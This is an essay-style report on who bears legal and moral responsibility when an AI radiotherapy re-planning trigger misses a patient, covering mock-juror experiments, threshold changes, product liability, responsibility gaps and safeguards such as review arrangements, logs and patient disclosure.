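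If the trigger flagged the patient at session 13 and the oncologist decided to continue with the old plan, the manufacturer faces little liability because its product worked. The flag strengthens the claim against the oncologist because it gives a definite date on which she could have acted.

An oncologist is not negligent merely because she disagreed with the software. Where few patients need a new plan, most of its flags may be false, so a reasonable oncologist would override many of them. Negligence depends on whether she looked at the scans and had a good reason for her decision. The Toronto review found that staff rarely write their reasons down. Without a record, an oncologist would have to reconstruct hers years later.

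Experiments with mock jurors suggest that overriding a correct flag would count against her. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which more than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a chest abnormality, then decided whether the radiologist was liable. The researchers randomly varied whether the case involved AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong.

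| What participants read about the brain bleed | Share who sided with the patient |
| --- | --- |
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | One-third |
| The AI found it | Nearly 75% |

These results might not help the hospital in the original case, where the trigger raised no flag. The radiologist in the experiment had looked at the scan and agreed with the AI, whereas nobody reviewed the invented patient's scans. A jury that learned the trigger's error rate might ask why the hospital had no way to find the patients it knew the trigger would miss.

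The same group then tested whether the radiologist's workflow affected how often people found fault. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 75% found fault. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*.

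This gives hospitals a legal reason to have therapists record their own view before they see the trigger's result. But it may not help in every case. AJMC (2026) notes that the study did not establish whether reading the scan twice reduces liability when the AI also misses the abnormality.

Other experiments concern advice about treatment, which is closer to re-planning. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German participants. All participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer who was harmed after the doctor chose a chemotherapy dose. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a different one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably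 careful doctor could have made the same decision.

| Participants | Accepted standard advice | Rejected standard advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,202 American adults | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| 248 German doctors | 6.03 | 5.31 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 |

All three groups judged the doctor less favourably for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it, and the difference was statistically significant in each group. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, whether the doctor accepted or rejected the advice made no significant difference to their judgements.

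The effect is modest. Even the doctors who rejected standard advice from the AI scored above the midpoint of 4 on average, so participants tended to find their decision reasonable. Their lower score may also partly reflect the non-standard treatment they then gave, since rejecting standard advice always meant departing from normal care.

Departments have no agreed standard for when to re-plan, so it is unclear which kind of advice a re-planning flag would be. If the oncologist's own department required a new CT after every flag, a court would probably see her override as a departure from normal care. If the department only asked her to take another look after a flag, she would have more freedom to disagree with it.

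These experiments test first impressions of short written cases, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case with each other. The results are also less relevant in England, where judges decide nearly all clinical negligence claims without a jury.

### If the hospital had changed the threshold

In the last variation, staff had complained about false alarms, and the hospital had made the threshold stricter. The patient's lawyers could ask an expert to rerun the software on the stored scans at the original threshold. If it flagged him at session 13, they would have strong evidence that the change led to the miss.

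They would still have to prove that the change was unreasonable. Any threshold misses some patients, and a hospital can legitimately choose a stricter one if it has checked the consequences. Its defence would be much stronger if it had tested the new setting on past patients, estimated how many more patients it would miss, and arranged another check on the spinal cord. It would have little defence if it had looked only at the fall in false alarms.

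British guidance, which suggests what a court might expect to find in the records, recommends that hospitals treat written procedures and protocols as controlled documents. These could include a version number, a formal process for making changes and the name of whoever authorised them. A threshold that determines which patients' scans staff review arguably belongs in such a document. If a physicist working alone changed the threshold, the patient might claim that the physicist was negligent, but the hospital would also have to explain why one person could make the change unchecked.

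The manufacturer's liability depends on whether it allowed hospitals to change the threshold. If the instructions give a permitted range, a hospital that stays within it is using the product as intended. The patient could then argue that the range was unsafe or that the manufacturer should have warned how many more patients a stricter setting would miss.

If the hospital went outside the range or altered the software, it might take on some of the manufacturer's obligations. Under the new Product Liability Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market or into service can be liable as its manufacturer. The AI Act will give a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system the duties of its provider. Moving a slider that the manufacturer supplied is unlikely to count as a substantial modification under either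 law, but retraining the model on the hospital's own patients might.

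## Where should responsibility lie, and which decisions should stay with people?

Before a department starts using a model, it has to decide who will look for cases the model misses, who can stop its use, and who will explain a miss to the patient. If a patient is injured, a court decides who pays.

### Knowledge and control

It seems unfair to blame someone for a harm she could not have known about or prevented. Matthias (2004) holds in *The responsibility gap* that a person is responsible for an action only if she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. He notes that being responsible can mean that she should be able to explain what she intended and believed, or that she deserves blame or praise. A clinician can therefore owe a patient an explanation without deserving blame.

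Suppose an oncologist treats 50 of the 200 head and neck patients in the example department. Each week she receives a list of her patients and signs off those the trigger has not flagged, about 300 unflagged results a year. Five of her patients need a new plan each year. At the sensitivity reported in Lausanne, the model misses one such patient about every three years, so she signs off roughly 900 unflagged results for each patient missed.

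If the list shows only names and "no flag", the clinician who signs it knows that the model is sometimes wrong but cannot tell when. She could order a dose calculation for any one patient, but not for all of them. Blaming her for a patient the model missed would be unfair, even though she signed. It would be reasonable to ask why she agreed to sign such a list, but more reasonable to ask why the hospital didn't give her a better one.

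She could reasonably answer for what she overlooked if the list came with the scans, the model's measurements and three minutes for each patient. That would take about 15 hours a year. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a review of AI in gynaecological cancer, argues similarly that a clinician's final authority is not enough if she cannot see the model's uncertainty or the reasons for its recommendation.

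### Can a miss be nobody's responsibility?

Matthias says that the operator of a machine is normally responsible for what it does if it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. He argues that this arrangement no longer works for machines that keep learning in use, because neither party can predict what the machines will do. He calls it a responsibility gap when nobody has enough control to deserve blame.

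The argument only partly fits re-planning models. The Lausanne thresholds stay fixed in use, and staff can check them by hand. The argument fits the Hong Kong deep learning model better, because people can test a neural network but cannot inspect it to see what it has failed to learn. Even so, a department can measure how often a fixed model misses patients who need re-planning. Matthias rejects this kind of answer because a low error rate does not guarantee that the model is right in a particular case. That seems too strict for medicine, where doctors often accept a known risk for good reasons.

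One reply to Matthias is that a hospital can accept responsibility before the model goes live, by committing to investigate misses, explain them to patients and compensate those harmed, even if no member of staff was careless. This is compatible with his account, because he says that an operator accepts responsibility by putting a machine into use. There may still be no individual who deserves blame, but patients could turn to the hospital. The commitment would do little for them, however, if the hospital never looked for misses.

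Another reply is that clinicians already answer for tools they cannot inspect, since few oncologists could check the calculations inside their planning software. They also cannot inspect their colleagues' reasoning, and Matthias himself observes that we judge what other people know by testing them and watching what they do. But physicists check planning software against measured doses, and hospitals examine and supervise their staff. A re-planning trigger would need comparable testing before a clinician could reasonably rely on it in the same way.

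Responsibility for re-planning could be assigned partly as it is for automatic contouring. Mackay, Banfill and Bernstein (2026), in *Royal College of Radiologists Guidance Statements on the Use of Auto-contouring*, give overall responsibility to the professional who approves the contours, and say that this person must understand the risks. This is usually the oncologist, but the Society of Radiographers reported in 2024 that it could also be a therapist or dosimetrist to whom the hospital had delegated the task. The rule works because contouring software always produces an outline for someone to approve. When a predictive model does not flag a patient for re-planning, staff have nothing to approve, so the same rule would leave nobody responsible for the patients most at risk of a missed re-plan.

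### When the nearest person takes the blame

A hospital might fill that gap by blaming whoever was closest to the patient. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how operators take the blame for failures in systems they barely control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they shut off pumps that were cooling it. The control room had no direct display of the water level, and the tank they used to infer it stayed full. Within two weeks, a newspaper headline blamed the accident mainly on human error.

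Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall in the few minutes they had. News reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Because of a software error, the machine indicated that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians repeated the treatment. Blame fell on the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain, and that investigators had spent months on the causes before the press reported the accidents.

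A missed adaptation resembles both kinds of case. As with the Therac-25, the harm emerges slowly and without publicity, which leaves time for a careful investigation. But the trigger may have worked as designed, and the therapist was looking at a scan that showed the change. An investigator could easily conclude that the software was sound and the therapist careless, without asking who had told her to check only the bones.

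In *From resistance to reliance*, an interview study of 18 radiologists, nine were willing to take full responsibility for AI-related errors. That is honourable, but a hospital should not let staff take full responsibility for errors they lack the time or information to prevent.

### Three ways to use the same model

Who should be responsible depends on more than the four degrees of handover described at the start, because a hospital can use the same flags either to add to its reviews or to replace them. The table compares three arrangements.

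| Arrangement | Who can detect a miss | Who can stop it | Who should answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add-only: staff review everyone, and the model can prompt an extra review | Therapists and oncologists, at the usual review | Any of them, by asking for a dose calculation or re-scan | Clinicians for what they saw and decided, and the hospital for keeping the reviews going |
| Clearing: staff skip the review of unflagged patients | An auditor, or a therapist who happens to notice | Whoever can restore the reviews | The hospital and the person who authorised clearing, and the manufacturer for any misleading claim about misses |
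| Default: the model's result takes effect unless someone overrides it | The clinician who receives the result, if she has time and information | The same clinician, before the result takes effect | The hospital for choosing the default, and the clinician for overrides she made or had a fair chance to make |

A hospital that wants a default for when nobody responds should make it the CT, because staff notice an unnecessary CT more easily than a missed patient.

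The clinician also needs time to intervene. Elish notes that people perform badly when they must take over from automation at the last moment. An oncologist may have a day or two to cancel or request a scan in offline re-planning, but in online adaptation she has minutes, while the patient is on the treatment couch.

If a model decided alone, no clinician would be answerable for individual patients. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) describes autonomous AI as "not currently permissible or well-evidenced". The college, which represents British clinical oncologists as well as radiologists, reports that some members think clinicians will always bear some responsibility, but says it is unclear what that would mean in practice. It wants a national deliberation on liability, covering options such as joint liability for manufacturers and hospitals.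 In *Expert clinicians must be at the forefront of AI healthcare revolution*, the college joins the Institute of Physics and Engineering in Medicine and the Society of Radiographers in asking regulators to make clear where responsibility lies between manufacturers, hospitals and professionals.

### Why clearing patients needs stronger evidence

If a model can only add patients for review, staff still review those it misses as they would have done without it, but using a model to clear patients from review removes the check that might have caught its errors.

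In the 2021 London test, therapists caught 27 of the 34 plans that needed action, but the alert flagged only 20 of those 27. If the department had used the alert to clear patients, therapists would have reviewed only the 48 plans it flagged, 45 fewer than the full 93. They would have caught 20 of the 34 plans that needed action if they had relied on their own judgement as before, and 26 if they had acted on every correct flag.

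A better model could make clearing safer than ordinary review, but small studies can't show whether it would. In the department of 200 patients, 20 of whom need a new plan, staff who catch 80% of those 20 unaided would miss four a year. The table shows how many the department would miss with a model that has the sensitivity reported in Lausanne, and with one whose sensitivity is at the bottom of that study's confidence interval. It assumes that staff act on every correct flag and are as good at catching the patients the model misses as any others who need a new plan.

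| Model's true sensitivity | Missed per year, add-only | Missed per year, clearing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 93% | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 66% | 1.4 | 6.8 |

An add-only model leaves fewer misses than the staff's four in both rows. A clearing model leaves fewer in the top row but more in the bottom row, and a study of 14 re-planned patients is too small to show which row applies to a department. Researchers would need to test a model with a true sensitivity of about 93% on about 45 patients who needed a new plan to be reasonably confident that it does better than the staff's 80%. This department would take more than two years to see that many.

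Add-only and clearing models also need different kinds of evidence. For an add-only model, a department mainly needs to know that the model finds some extra patients without too many false alarms. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) suggests a suitable measure, the enhanced detection rate. This is the number of cases that staff missed and the AI found, divided by all confirmed cases. In London, it would be 6 out of 34, or 18%. For a clearing model, the department needs to know how many unflagged patients have a failed plan, which requires the kind of audit described earlier.

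This supports the Royal College of Radiologists' principle that regulation should require more evidence as a task becomes more autonomous and its possible effect on patients grows.

### The case against an add-only rule

An add-only rule saves no reviewing time, and false alarms add work. If a weekly review takes three minutes, staff spend about 70 hours a year reviewing all 200 patients, and letting the model clear patients would save most of that time. Where a physicist or oncologist attends every review, the saving could be several times larger. A short-staffed department might use those hours to produce new plans sooner, which could help more patients than the reviews do.

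The rule may also fail to protect patients if therapists look less carefully because they know the software is checking. In the bottom row of the table, the add-only arrangement would be better than staff working alone only if therapists caught more than 41% of the patients the model missed. If their detection fell by the same proportion as in the Nottingham mammogram study, it would drop from 80% to about 44%, just above that threshold.

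If therapists stopped looking for changes altogether, the model alone would be clearing patients, which nobody had approved. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis AI with radiology reporting workflows*, a consultation draft, warns of this "scope creep", in which hospitals gradually extend their use of AI beyond what has been validated. A department could watch for it by counting how many changes therapists report before the model flags them.

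These objections are reasons to measure attention and workload, but they do not justify clearing patients on weak evidence. A department could also reduce the work without giving up review. It could review unflagged patients every two weeks instead of every week, which would roughly halve the work but could mean finding a problem a week later. Or it could clear only patients whose planned spinal cord dose is far below the limit and who face little other risk from a missed adaptation.

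### What an answerable arrangement needs

The hospital should make one named person responsible for the threshold. That person should be able to explain why it is set where it is, how many patients it is likely to miss, and who agreed to that number. The role should probably go to a senior oncologist who takes advice from a physicist and consults patients. In its monitoring guidance, the Royal College of Radiologists asks departments to name someone responsible for monitoring, who should report regularly to the clinical director.

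The owner cannot simply accept the manufacturer's setting. The guidance describes a breast screening site where a routine upgrade to the mammography software tripled the AI's recall rate, to nearly half of all studies. Staff had to set a new threshold for the new version. British regulations already require an inventory of such software, including its version and installation dates, but the guidance does not list the threshold among the required details. A department should add the threshold to its inventory, with the date and author of every change.

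The named owner may not know enough for the role and will need training and protected time. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *12 key points to remember for AI deployment*, only 29% of those who deploy medical AI consider themselves familiar with the EU's rules on medical devices and surveillance.

Clinicians should record a reason whenever they override a flag. At the Lausanne model's reported accuracy, the department would have about 44 flags a year, so recording reasons would take little time. The form could list the considerations that McGill's tick-boxes leave out, along with "dose recalculated and acceptable". *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a review on head and neck cancer, says that evaluations should document how clinicians review, override or act on a model's recommendations, even before researchers have established the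 model's accuracy.

The software should also record results that don't trigger a flag, about 7,000 a year in this department. Each entry needs the measurements, the software version, the threshold, and whether a person checked the scan for change that day. Without these details, nobody could later explain why the software didn't flag a patient.

A log that covers only therapists and oncologists could make them easier to blame. For example, it would show that a therapist clicked "no change" at session 13, but not that a manager had earlier cancelled the weekly review. Hospitals should record decisions about staffing, reviews and thresholds in the same log. *Beyond the algorithm*, an ethics review covering radiology and oncology, similarly calls for an explicit division of labour, with organisational oversight and logs.

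Records can also help staff improve. Doolan, in *Detecting automation bias*, found that three of four therapists corrected automatic contours less than they had when the department first tested the software. In the ten days after the therapists saw these findings, one therapist's average agreement score with the software fell from 0.95 to 0.66, which suggests that the therapist had started correcting more. This is only one person over ten days, and more correction does not prove better contours, but the feedback took little effort.

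Someone must be able to suspend the model without asking the manufacturer or waiting for a committee. The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance lists temporary suspension among the possible responses to falling sensitivity or growing disagreement between staff and the AI. In its example, disagreement rises from 3% to 8% between two audits, which prompts a review of the cases and closer monitoring. Suspending a model that can only add reviews removes an extra check, but if the model has been clearing patients without human review, the department must restore every review that day. It may be reluctant to do so if it has given the reviewers other work.

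Therapists should have the authority to stop the model for an individual patient. In *The impact of emerging technologies on education, roles and career progression* (Buijs, Sousa and colleagues, 2026), the specialist therapists surveyed agreed that new technology is shifting their work towards validation, quality assurance and clinical decisions. A hospital that gives therapists those duties without the authority to act on what they find puts them in the position Elish describes.

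They also need to know to speak up. The college's guidance includes an invented case in which a radiographer sees an abnormality on a child's brain scan but says nothing, assuming that the AI will mark it as urgent. The AI was not designed for children, and the report is delayed by several hours. The department then keeps the tool for adults and moves every child's scan to the top of the list. A radiotherapy department could likewise keep its trigger but always review patients with feeding tubes or swelling, whom a neck measurement may miss.

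### What patients should be told

Many patients are willing to accept AI but know little about how hospitals use it. Springer, Hambsch and colleagues (2025), in *Digital support and artificial intelligence in cancer patients undergoing radiation therapy*, surveyed 154 patients in Leipzig, where AI helps with contouring and, for some patients, adaptive treatment. Only 16% felt adequately informed about AI in their radiotherapy, though 79% would agree to its use. When asked what they trusted most, 65% chose a doctor and AI together, and nobody chose AI alone. The largest groups had breast or prostate cancer, and few other cancers were well represented, so head and neck patients may feel differently.

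Patients disagree about whether and how often they should be asked to consent to the use of AI in their care. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, some thought that agreeing to treatment already covered AI, some wanted to give broad consent once, and others wanted to be asked every time. One member of the public interviewed for *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer* thought patients should have a choice until a tool was tried and tested. By that standard, patients should have a choice about today's re-planning models, which are not yet tried and tested.

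If a model can only add to the reviews staff already do, a line in the information leaflet may be enough, because staff review the patient anyway. If the model can clear patients without a staff review, the hospital should tell patients before treatment that staff may not check their scans for change unless the software flags them, and that the software misses some people who need a new plan. "We use AI to support your care" would be true but would omit both facts.

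The explanation to patients can be short. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* found that disclosing the use of AI did not greatly reduce satisfaction, and that participants preferred the briefest wording. Patients may want more detail about AI used in re-planning, because a missed adaptation is more serious than a badly written message.

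Patients should also be able to ask for human review. The closest evidence is *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, in which most participants wanted the option to opt out of AI. Under an add-only rule, opting out would only remove a second check, and staff should explain that. Under a clearing arrangement, a weekly review for a patient who asked for one would take about 20 minutes of staff time over the whole course, at three minutes a week. A department that could not offer this to the few who ask would struggle to justify clearing everyone else.

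But a right to ask mostly protects patients who know about it and feel able to use it. In Leipzig, older and less educated patients trusted new technology less, and they may not be the ones who ask. The hospital should therefore use medical criteria to decide who needs a human review, and treat patients' requests as an addition. It should also tell all patients to report if their mask becomes loose, since they may feel the change before anyone measures it.
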